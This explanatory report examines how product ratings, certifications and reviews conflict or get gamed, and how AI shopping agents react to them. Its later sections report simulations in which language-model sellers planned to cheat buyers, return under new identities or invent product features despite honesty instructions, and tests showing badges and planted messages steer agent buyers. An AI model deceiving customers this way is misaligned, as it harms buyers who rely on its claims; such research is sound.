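A lenient laboratory does not explain every conflict. NEWS WIRE's *Seven of ten sunscreens sold in New Zealand fail their SPF label* (2026) covers an October 2026 test by the consumer group Consumer NZ. Six of the seven failures measured SPF 30 or more, while a Coola lotion labelled SPF 50 measured 14. The distributors of Invisible Zinc responded with a 2021 report from the same laboratory Consumer NZ had used, and said the formula had not changed. Consumer NZ pointed out that volunteers and laboratories vary, and that a company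 may have tested a carefully prepared development sample rather than the sunscreen it later made in bulk.

More tests would help, but they are expensive. *Characterization of sun protection performance*, a German-language review, describes a large trial in which many laboratories tested the same sunscreens and got widely different results despite the strict standard. The trial's researchers recommended combining results from three or four laboratories. Consumer NZ paid about $7,000 per product for one laboratory's result. The British consumer group Which? retests any sunscreen that fails and goes by the result that two out of three tests agree on, according to its *Is there a problem with sunscreen?* The retests use the same bottle, so they guard against a fluke in the test but cannot show whether other batches are better.

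### Maine lobster: one fishery, two standards

In September 2022, Seafood Watch, a programme of the Monterey Bay Aquarium, advised consumers to avoid American lobster. At the time, the Maine lobster fishery held a certificate from the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), whose blue label marks seafood from fisheries that meet its standard for sustainable fishing. An agent shopping for sustainable seafood would have found both a certificate and a warning for Maine lobster.

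Lobsters were plentiful, but the warning was about the North Atlantic right whale, of which fewer than 350 were left. The whales can get tangled in the ropes that connect lobster traps on the seabed to buoys on the surface.

The MSC's standard covers the state of the stock, the fishery's effect on the environment, and its management, including whether it complies with the law. An independent assessor scores the fishery out of 100 on a list of indicators. To pass, the fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 in each of the three areas. For an endangered species, the assessor considers whether this fishery's direct effects are likely to hinder the species' recovery. The Maine lobster fishery passed partly because nobody had traced a right whale's death to its gear.

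Seafood Watch also scores stocks, other species, management and habitat, but it rates fisheries whether or not they apply to be rated. Most entanglements cannot be traced to any one fishery, so Seafood Watch took a more cautious view and treated all fisheries that used this kind of rope in the whales' range as a risk. It also judged the existing protections too weak for the species to recover. The two bodies mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof when a whale dies in rope that cannot be traced.

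The contradiction lasted about three months. In July 2022 a US federal judge had ruled that the government's measures to protect right whales from the lobster fishery broke federal law. The MSC's standard requires legal compliance, so in November the MSC announced that it would suspend the certificate from 15 December. The suspension made the two verdicts agree, but the MSC acted because of the court ruling, not because of new evidence that Maine's lobster boats were killing whales.

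The supermarket chain Whole Foods bought wild seafood only if the MSC had certified it or Seafood Watch had given it one of its two better ratings. It therefore kept buying Maine lobster after Seafood Watch's warning, because the MSC still certified it, and stopped when the MSC suspended the certificate. An agent that accepts a product if either body approves it in effect follows the more lenient body in each case. Requiring both approvals would make it follow the stricter one.

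Later events supported both sides. In December 2022 Congress declared that the existing whale protections satisfied the law until the end of 2028. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled that the fisheries agency had been wrong to rely on worst-case assumptions about the danger to whales. In early 2024 federal investigators linked the rope on a young right whale found dead in Massachusetts to Maine lobster gear, the kind of evidence the assessors had lacked in 2022.

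When two bodies rate a lobster fishery differently because of its possible harm to whales, an agent needs to know whether the user wants to avoid only fisheries that have been shown to harm whales or any fishery that might. Finding out which body measured more accurately will not settle the conflict. If the user cares only about whether lobster is being overfished, the warning about whales has little bearing on the choice.

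### Star ratings and test scores

"Quality" can also mean different things. In *Navigating by the Stars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared average Amazon user ratings with Consumer Reports test scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories. They chose categories in which most buyers share standards for what makes one product better than another, so differences in taste should matter less than for novels or perfume.

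Within a product category, the correlation between star ratings and test scores averaged 0.18. If scores follow a bell curve, the product with more stars also has the higher test score in about 56 per cent of pairs, which is not much better than chance. The six ESG raters agreed with each other considerably more.

Small samples explain part of the gap. Suppose that individual reviews of a toaster typically differ from its long-run average by 1.2 stars. The uncertainty in an average of *n* reviews is then:

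typical error = 1.2 ÷ √n

An average rating based on 16 reviews has a typical error of 0.3 stars, so a toaster with 4.3 stars may be no better liked than one with 4.0. The typical error falls to 0.06 stars with 400 reviews, and the same gap would then probably reflect a real difference. De Langhe and colleagues found that many products had too few reviews for their averages to be informative. In their experiments, shoppers relied heavily on the average and hardly adjusted for the number of reviews.

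Larger samples would not remove the effect of price on user ratings. Among products with equal test scores, users gave higher ratings to expensive products and premium brands. Buyers may assume that an expensive blender is good, or may enjoy owning it for reasons that a laboratory does not test. User ratings also failed to predict resale prices, although they probably would if they tracked durability and performance.

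The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three replies. Winer and Fader considered the low correlation neither surprising nor important, because users and testers judge different things. Simonson questioned whether laboratory test performance is what matters to consumers. Kozinets objected that average ratings are only a small part of what people learn from each other online, where written reviews explain the stars. De Langhe and colleagues replied that average ratings are indeed narrow, but maintained that performance matters and that shoppers trust stars as a measure of it far more than they should.

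The replies defend reviews convincingly, but stars still aren't a good substitute for tests. The test score is more useful to someone who wants a blender that crushes ice. For someone who wants headphones that stay comfortable on a long flight, reviews may be the better source, particularly if the agent reads what reviewers wrote about comfort. An agent that averages stars and test scores into one number for "quality" serves neither user well.

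### What a pass mark leaves out

A certificate, or a label such as "50+", gives less information than a rating. For example, it doesn't show how far a product exceeded the threshold, so sunscreens that measure SPF 60 and SPF 90 get the same label.

Thresholds also distort how much testers seem to disagree. Suppose a sunscreen needs a measured SPF of at least 60 to pass, and its true SPF is exactly 60. If errors fall evenly on either side, it passes half of its tests. Two laboratories would then give opposite verdicts half the time, and could do so with measurements as close as 59 and 61. If they measured another sunscreen at 62 and 90, both would pass it. An agent that sees only the verdicts would wrongly conclude that the laboratories disagreed more about the first sunscreen.

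CHOICE divides a sunscreen's measured SPF by the SPF claimed on its label and reports the result as a percentage. Neutrogena Sheer Zinc, labelled 50 and measured at 24, would get 48 per cent, while Invisible Zinc, also labelled 50 but measured at 38, would get 76 per cent. A pass-or-fail result would not show this difference, because both products would fail.

The test date is usually missing as well. The 63.1 result that Invisible Zinc's maker sent to CHOICE was from 2017. The label also doesn't identify the sample. *Improving the regulation of sunscreens in Australia*, a presentation by TGA officials (Clarke, Kerr and Jin, 2026), explains that companies may rely on tests of a pilot or representative formula from the development stage. No rule sets how often they must retest, and they don't have to publish the results. An SPF label can therefore be based on an old test of a formula that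 was never sold.

Finally, a label may give little information about what its standard covers. SPF measures protection against the UVB rays that cause sunburn, and a separate broad-spectrum test covers the UVA rays that penetrate deeper. All ten sunscreens in Consumer NZ's study passed the broad-spectrum test, including the Coola lotion with an SPF of 14. An agent that treated "passed broad-spectrum test" as general approval would have recommended that lotion.

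An agent can ask for the test report and check the measured value, date, batch and laboratory, but companies don't always release these reports. The cosmetics company Natio told Consumer NZ that three accredited laboratories had confirmed its sunscreen's SPF, but it would not release their reports. An agent should give such a statement less weight than a report it can read.

More detail on a label is not always useful, however. In *A proposal for simplifying the labelling of sunscreens*, Diffey (2026) proposes replacing the SPF number with two categories, divided at about SPF 30. Diffey modelled a person with very sensitive skin who spent 14 sunny days outdoors and reapplied sunscreen every two hours. SPF 30 and SPF 50 both kept reddening mild, and in stronger tropical sun a thick layer of SPF 30 protected slightly better than a thinner layer of SPF 50. On this view, separating SPF 30 from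 SPF 50 on a label requires precision that laboratories can't reliably deliver and users hardly need. But a simpler label would still depend on the test behind it. Lean Screen would have gone into the higher category because its certificate showed SPF 64.

Australia is now revising its rules. The options in the TGA's consultation paper included requiring accredited laboratories, and the officials' presentation also listed regular tests of the finished product and publication of the data. The TGA received 119 submissions on the paper, according to its *Improvements to the regulation of sunscreens in Australia* (2026). In October 2026 the TGA proposed stricter testing requirements but left changes to SPF labels for further consultation, according to Xinhua's *Australia moves to tighten sunscreen rules amid concerns over SPF claims* (2026).

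### The EU's rules for sustainability labels

The European Union has gone further on environmental and social claims. Directive (EU) 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, has applied since 27 September 2026 and covers any voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. This includes the MSC's blue label but not an SPF number. Companies selling to consumers may display such a mark only if a public authority established it or if it is based on a certification scheme that meets certain conditions.

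The scheme must publish its requirements and be open on fair terms to every company able to comply. Its owner must consult experts and other interested parties when setting the requirements, and must suspend or withdraw the label from companies that break them. A third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the company, must monitor compliance. A maker can therefore no longer design its own green label and use it without independent checks.

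The directive also bans general claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. A company may not present a claim about one part of a product as if it covered the whole, so it cannot call the contents recycled when only the packaging is.

These rules should make the existence of a certificate more informative and its scope easier to look up. They do not require labels to show the margin or the date of the last inspection. They also do not set a minimum level that every scheme must demand, so two labels with very different fishing standards could both comply.

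Another provision applies to services that compare products and tell consumers about their environmental or social characteristics. The provider must explain how it compares products, which products and suppliers it covers, and how it keeps the information up to date. An AI agent that ranks products by sustainability for European shoppers could well count as such a service, and its provider would then have to disclose how it handles conflicting labels.

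## How are scores bought, faked and optimised for?

Gaming a score means raising it without improving the product. The EU's label rules target one kind, in which a company designs a green label and awards it to itself. Companies can also hire a lenient inspector, send false data to a certifier that doesn't check, buy a seal with easy terms, or pay for reviews. All of these help bad products get good scores, and an agent can work out how much information a score loses as a result.

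### What gaming does to a seal

Suppose a shop sells 100 good products and 100 bad ones, and 80 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones carry a seal. The seal's likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, and a sealed product has an 80 per cent chance of being good. Now suppose half of the 80 unsealed bad products get the seal too. Then 60 bad products carry it, the ratio falls to 80/60, or 1.33, and the chance that a sealed product is good falls to 57 per cent.

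| | Good products with the seal | Bad products with the seal | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a sealed product is good | Chance that an unsealed product is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaming | 80 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Half of the unsealed bad products obtain it | 80 | 60 | 1.33 | 57% | 33% |
| All of them obtain it | 80 | 100 | 0.8 | 44% | 100% |

The seal looks the same in every row, and the good products haven't changed. An agent that still used a ratio of 4 after the first round of gaming would expect 20 of every 100 products it buys with the seal to be bad, but 43 would be. A missing seal also becomes weaker evidence against a product.

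In general, if *g* is the share of good products with the seal, *b* the share of bad products that had it originally, and *s* the share of the remaining bad products that obtain it by gaming:

likelihood ratio = g ÷ (b + s × (1 − b))

With the numbers above, the ratio reaches 1 when three quarters of the bad products that lacked the seal have obtained it. Beyond that point, the seal is evidence that a product is bad. The seal's value therefore depends on who can get it, however demanding the written standard looks.

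### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Some of the best evidence on paid inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order has required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

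The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a reformed system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of that year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors.

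At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 93 per cent met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat readings put 59 per cent above it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just inside the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of the permitted level, compared with 19 per cent in the repeat readings. They reported such levels even for some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a safe number cost less than measuring a low one. An agent has reason to be suspicious when many results only just pass. Honest makers could produce the same pattern by aiming for the threshold, but the repeat readings ruled that out in Gujarat.

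The results for all pollutants limit how informative the audits could have been. Of every 100 repeat readings at ordinary plants, about 44 were over the limit, but auditors had reported only about 15 as over. They had therefore reported at least 29 of the 44 as compliant, so a report of compliance had a likelihood ratio of at most 44/29, or about 1.5. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 7 under the reformed system.

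The reform made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report a bad reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the reform applied. The difference therefore came from the incentives, which an agent can't learn from the auditor's name or accreditation alone. Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

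The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeat visits. Some false reporting also continued. Under the reform, auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants just inside the particulate limit, against 14 per cent in the repeat readings. Plants also knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters harder on the day, and even an honest auditor would have missed this.

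### A label for a petrol-powered alarm clock

A company doesn't need a lenient inspector if the certifier doesn't inspect. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, began an undercover test of Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, then sought the label for 20 products that did not exist.

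Energy Star approved 15 of the 20 fake products, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. The clock had gone through an automated system that flagged only unusual numbers, and officials thought probably nobody had read the description. The programme did question a dehumidifier that the fake company claimed was 20 per cent more efficient than the best approved model, but it asked the company to confirm the figure by email and accepted its reply.

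Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body. For a ventilating fan, officials asked the testing institute, learned that it had never tested the fan, and rejected the application. They rejected a light bulb after a similar check. But for the air cleaner, investigators left the safety file number blank and said by email that the product met the standard, and Energy Star approved it. Of the 16 products that needed no outside verification, the programme approved 14 and rejected none.

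Requiring an outside test worked only when someone contacted the tester. An agent can make the same check by looking a product up in the certifier's or laboratory's own records. A logo on a product page is weak evidence, because the fake companies could download Energy Star's logos before any of their products had qualified.

GAO did not measure how many real Energy Star products fell short or test the checks made after products went on sale. Manufacturers also tested each other's products, and complaints from competitors had led to action over some LG refrigerators. Rivals can measure a product's electricity use, but they would find it much harder to measure how a competitor treats its workers. Earlier investigators had also found that manufacturers might use computer controls to manipulate the results of laboratory energy tests.

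From January 2011, Energy Star required tests in accredited laboratories and certification by a third party, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), and it expanded the testing of products already on sale. In 2010, most products had still qualified for the logo on the maker's own declaration. An agent that judged the label by evidence from before the change would trust it too little.

### Privacy seals on less trustworthy websites

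A seal can be worse than useless if bad sellers are more eager to get it than good ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. A website that sends junk mail may gain more from looking safe than an honest site does, so if the seal is easy to get, the junk mailer is more likely to apply.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested for adverse selection across about half a million popular websites. He measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, where he served on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address, counted the messages that followed, and scanned the site's downloads for spyware.

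TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals. Of the 924 sites in Edelman's sample with its seal, 5.4 per cent failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without it. Edelman's counts imply that 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones had the seal, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Seeing the seal should therefore have slightly lowered an agent's estimate of the chance that a site was trustworthy, from 97.5 to 94.6 per cent. The association remained after Edelman controlled for popularity, and among sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

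A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites failed, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, but with so few failures the advantage was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate went against the seal, though this was not significant either. The evidence against TRUSTe's seal is therefore stronger than the evidence for BBBOnLine's.

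Responding to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Of four sites that Edelman had singled out, TRUSTe said that two were no longer in its programme and that a third site had been on its list because of a database error.

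The objection to SiteAdvisor is partly right. Neither seal limited how many emails a site could send or what software it could bundle with downloads. A site could follow TRUSTe's privacy rules and still flood its users with mail, so part of the conflict is scope divergence. But a test that was equally harsh on all sites would not explain why the certified ones did worse. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, also alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised. The settlement barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

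The seal also appears to have become less reliable as more sites obtained it. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 holders in January 2006 did. Edelman judged all of them by their later behaviour, so the early figures are approximate. The decline probably happened because reputable founding members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could then use. An agent that had estimated the seal's reliability from its early members would have trusted the later ones too much.

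### Paid and filtered reviews

Reviews are easier to fake than certificates because anyone can write one. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for a Canadian campaign group, describes a black market in reviews on Amazon and Google Maps. Sellers recruit reviewers through platforms such as Facebook and offer free products or commissions for five stars, while specialised websites coordinate people or bots. Language models have made fake reviews even easier to write. Singapore's competition regulator alleges that one provider sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). The provider allegedly combined AI-written reviews, reviewers paid through Telegram, and a dashboard where clients could manage their ratings.

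A company can also mislead shoppers by hiding genuine reviews. In August 2026 a New Zealand court ordered Brand Developers, the company behind The TV Shop, to pay NZ$1,104,000, partly for its handling of reviews. News Wire's *Countdown timers and filtered reviews are now a legal risk* (2026) reports that staff praised the company's products without disclosing where they worked, and that some had not used them. The company's website also held back reviews of one, two or three stars unless the customer answered a follow-up email, and for part of 2020 it published no low ratings.

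Filtering out low ratings can distort an average more than adding a large number of fake reviews. Suppose 100 buyers review a ladder: 40 give it five stars, 20 give four, 10 give three, 10 give two and 20 give one. The true average is 3.5. If the seller publishes only the four- and five-star reviews, the average rises to 4.67. The seller would have to add 350 fake five-star reviews to reach the same average.

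More reviews don't help in either case, because a larger sample reduces only random error. An agent that based its confidence on the number of reviews would be most confident about the ladder with 350 fake reviews. It would do better to check whether the seller controls which reviews appear, and whether the low ratings found for similar products are missing.

A US federal rule bans six practices and allows civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). These penalties raise the expected cost of buying reviews, but their deterrent effect also depends on how often regulators catch the buyers.

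### When shopping agents reward a seal

A maker has a financial reason to fake a seal when the extra sales would earn more than the false certificate costs. Suppose the certificate costs $20,000 and each extra sale earns $2, so the maker breaks even at 10,000 extra sales. If human shoppers hardly notice the seal and it adds only 2,000 sales, the maker loses $16,000. If a popular shopping agent accepts only products with the seal and it adds 50,000 sales, the maker gains $80,000.

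When an agent starts filtering on a seal, it weakens the evidence that led it to do so. An agent might learn from past purchases that good products are four times as likely as bad ones to carry a seal (a likelihood ratio of 4). Once it filters on the seal, cheats have more reason to get one, which pulls the ratio down towards 1. Past data can't show this drop in advance, because it comes from a time when cheats had less to gain from the seal. An agent with many users therefore needs to keep re-estimating a seal's value after it starts using the seal as a filter.

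*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played every buyer and seller. A seller earned $4 from an honestly described high-quality item and $1 from an honestly described low-quality one. Passing off a low-quality item as high-quality earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4. Buyers discovered the quality after the purchase and gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which became public after a delay.

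The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. None had been told to cheat, but every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. About 63 per cent showed an intention to return under a new identity, and 43 per cent to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings had appeared. A good record is therefore weak evidence about a seller that is about to leave, and a seller with no record may be a cheat that has started again.

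In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. A successful challenge turned the cheat's $6 profit into a $2 loss, so cheating was less profitable than honestly selling high-quality goods once buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462.

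The size of that effect is uncertain because each version had only five runs. When sellers could exchange messages and were under financial pressure, the market without deposits had only 7 to 10 counterfeit sales per run. Deposits nearly eliminated these sales when the pressure came from higher platform fees or debt, but made little difference in a price war (8.0 with deposits, 9.8 without).

### A penalty based only on complaints

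Deposits require someone to establish whether a claim was false. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty for a marketplace that has only customers' complaints as evidence. The paper simulates competition among 30 brands, with product listings written by one of four language models, all released by 2025. Under pressure to win sales, and despite various instructions to be honest, the models invented between 43 and 93 per cent of the product features they added. Models acting as buyers preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one at least 80 per cent of the time. Sellers therefore have a reason to rewrite descriptions for AI buyers even without ratings.

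The marketplace gives each seller a reputation between 0 and 1, which recovers a little every round and falls by a penalty:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − allowance)

The penalty is zero if the complaint rate is below the allowance, and *c* sets its overall strength. The allowance exists because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. With 5 per cent of them doing so and an allowance of 7.5 per cent, an honest seller normally loses nothing. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, on the assumption that buyers are less likely to question their claims and so complain less about each lie. With λ set at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of 0 for the same excess of complaints.

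Honest sellers kept all their sales under this scheme, compared with 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty. Dishonest sellers lost reputation and therefore customers. But the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became much more honest only when software also reminded them, after their rating fell, to reconsider their recent changes. With a lasting version of this reminder, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. In practice, sellers would have to agree to run that software.

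The scheme works without the marketplace knowing whether sellers' claims are true, as long as some buyers can tell. It breaks down when misled customers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. It can therefore discipline sellers on experience qualities, which buyers can judge through use, such as whether a jacket is waterproof. Credence attributes, which buyers can't verify even after use, still require an inspector.

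### Certificates that are costly to fake

Certificates can still carry information if a false claim costs more than a true one. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, but a high fee alone does not make false claims more expensive than true ones, since good and bad applicants both pay it. An unannounced inspection does, because a clean plant passes at no extra cost, while a dirty plant has to clean up or bribe someone. The deposits in the simulated market worked the same way, because only sellers who lied stood to lose them.

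The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence for this view, since the reform made the same kind of audit far more truthful. Energy Star's two rejections also support it, though on a very small scale. Legal liability could have a similar effect on certifiers. Edelman proposed making them liable for careless certifications. He noted that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its seal, and that BBBOnLine's disclaimed liability for listings. An agent can look up such terms, and should give less weight to a seal whose issuer accepts no responsibility for it.

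In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a payment system for AI agents that holds the buyer's money until an "evaluator agent" decides whether the seller has delivered what it promised. They warn that attackers could compromise the evaluator. An evaluator chosen and paid by the seller would also have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat.

When certification is strict, fewer good products obtain it. BBBOnLine reported only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants. Some manufacturers told GAO in 2011 that they might reduce their participation in Energy Star because of the cost of third-party testing.

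Suppose a strict seal is given to 40 of 100 good products and 4 of 100 bad ones. Its likelihood ratio is 10, and a sealed product has a 91 per cent chance of being good, compared with 57 per cent for the gamed seal. An unsealed product still has a 38 per cent chance of being good. An agent that bought only sealed products would rarely buy a bad one, but it would never consider 60 of the 100 good ones, including those from small makers that could not afford the inspection.

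## What do AI agents do with ratings and conflicting sources now?

Most shopping agents have no fixed rule, such as "buy only sealed products", that would make their choices predictable. Instead, a language model reads the page, including any ratings and badges, and picks a product. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions. Researchers have studied how the models choose by changing one detail of a shop page at a time, or by giving a model contradictory sources and measuring which one influenced its answer.

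### Eight products on a mock shop page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. Each page showed eight real Amazon products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. An AI model looked at a screenshot and put one product in the cart, after being told to choose what would suit a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers made 500 pages with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so differences in the products' real quality can't explain the results. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

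The simplest test of ratings showed models eight listings that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. A model choosing at random would fail to choose that listing 87.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o failed 71.7 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.5 57.3 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7 per cent, GPT-4.1 15.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 6.7 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash never failed. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some models did not detect the small differences in these tests, while others detected them but dismissed them as trivial or as a display error. When the differences were larger, with ratings ranging from 3.0 to 4.5, GPT-4o's failure rate fell to 7.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's to 4.7 per cent.

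To estimate how much each detail counts when everything varies at once, the researchers fitted a formula that gives every product a score:

chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all eight products

The score is the sum of separate contributions from the rating, price, number of reviews, badges and position. Adding *x* to the score multiplies the odds of choosing the product by e^x. For GPT-4.1, a full star adds 8.3, so an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.83 and multiplies the odds by about 2.3. If GPT-4.1 picked a product 10 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, an extra 0.1 stars would raise that to 20.3 per cent. The table shows how other changes would affect a product that starts at 10 per cent, and its row for reviews follows from the same estimates.

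| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

"Overall Pick" is an endorsement from the shop. The researchers assigned it at random, so here it carried no information about quality. The models couldn't know that, and a genuine endorsement would deserve some weight. But the result shows how much a seller could gain from an unearned badge. If Gemini 2.5 Flash did all the shopping, a maker with a tenth of the sales could quadruple them with the badge.

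The models were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, which is reasonable because sellers pay for the tag. But sponsored products usually also get better positions, and position had a larger effect than the tag. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row counted for as much as an extra quarter of a star. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to ignore position and put price first greatly reduced the influence of the "Overall Pick" badge, so users can weaken a badge's influence by stating a preference. The badge and the tag had similar effects in a plain text list and on a web page.

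An extra 0.1 stars counted for about as much as tripling the number of reviews. It would also have let a seller raise the price by 28 to 67 per cent, depending on the model, without losing sales. That is a large effect for a difference that may be due to chance when there are few reviews. The fitted formula simply adds the effect of the rating to the effect of the review count, so it can't show whether the models gave small rating gaps less weight when there were few reviews.

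Sellers can also win sales without changing the rating. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title to appeal to an AI buyer and told it not to invent features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few had large ones. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title began with its size and material and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward. By comparison, an extra 0.1 stars would add about 10 points to the share of a product that GPT-4.1 already picked a tenth of the time.

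### Ratings first, then price, then persuasion

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with human shoppers. Ten of the models were from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, two sizes of GPT-4o, and three sizes each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5). The other seven were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Llama 4, and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent had two product pages open in a test shop and had to put the better product in the cart. The products were of the same kind, with prices within 50 per cent of each other and ratings within 10 points out of 100.

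On some pages, the researchers added one of ten short messages under the product's title. One called the product the top pick of the review site Wirecutter, and another said that leading experts recommended it. Others called it a best seller or a limited edition, offered free shipping, or warned that a newer version was available. In further rounds, the researchers used pairs with equal ratings, then pairs with equal ratings and prices.

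The table shows how much each feature changed the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points. "Original pairs" could differ in both rating and price.

| | Higher rating, original pairs | Lower price, original pairs | Lower price, equal ratings | Added message, original pairs | Added message, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
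| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Humans | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – |

An effect of 61.8 points means that GPT-5 picked the higher-rated of two otherwise similar products about 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent for humans. The human figures come from 30 people recruited online, who each made 50 choices and had their own tastes, so they are not a standard for good shopping. A few models' choices hardly depended on quality. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, nearly always picked the product it viewed first, whatever its rating.

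GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to consider ratings first, then price, then the added message, roughly in that order. Price had a modest effect when ratings differed and a very large one when they were equal. The message mattered most when ratings and price were both equal. Claude Sonnet 4 fits this pattern less well, because the message strongly affected its choices in every round and the effect of price when ratings were equal was not statistically significant.

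Choosing by rating first works badly when the rating is weak evidence. Amazon stars, for example, are weak evidence of how well a product performs in laboratory tests. A slightly higher star rating shouldn't outweigh a large price saving or a poor laboratory result.

A message about Wirecutter or experts would be useful evidence if it were true. But the researchers wrote the messages themselves, and the agents saw only the two product pages, so they could not check the messages against an independent source. A seller who can place such a message under a product's title has a good chance of winning the sale over a rival with the same price and rating.

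### Fake deals and fake shops

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports tests from autumn 2026 in which nine AI models went on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37 per cent of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. An agent can evidently avoid an obvious fake, but a seal from a lenient certifier is much harder to recognise.

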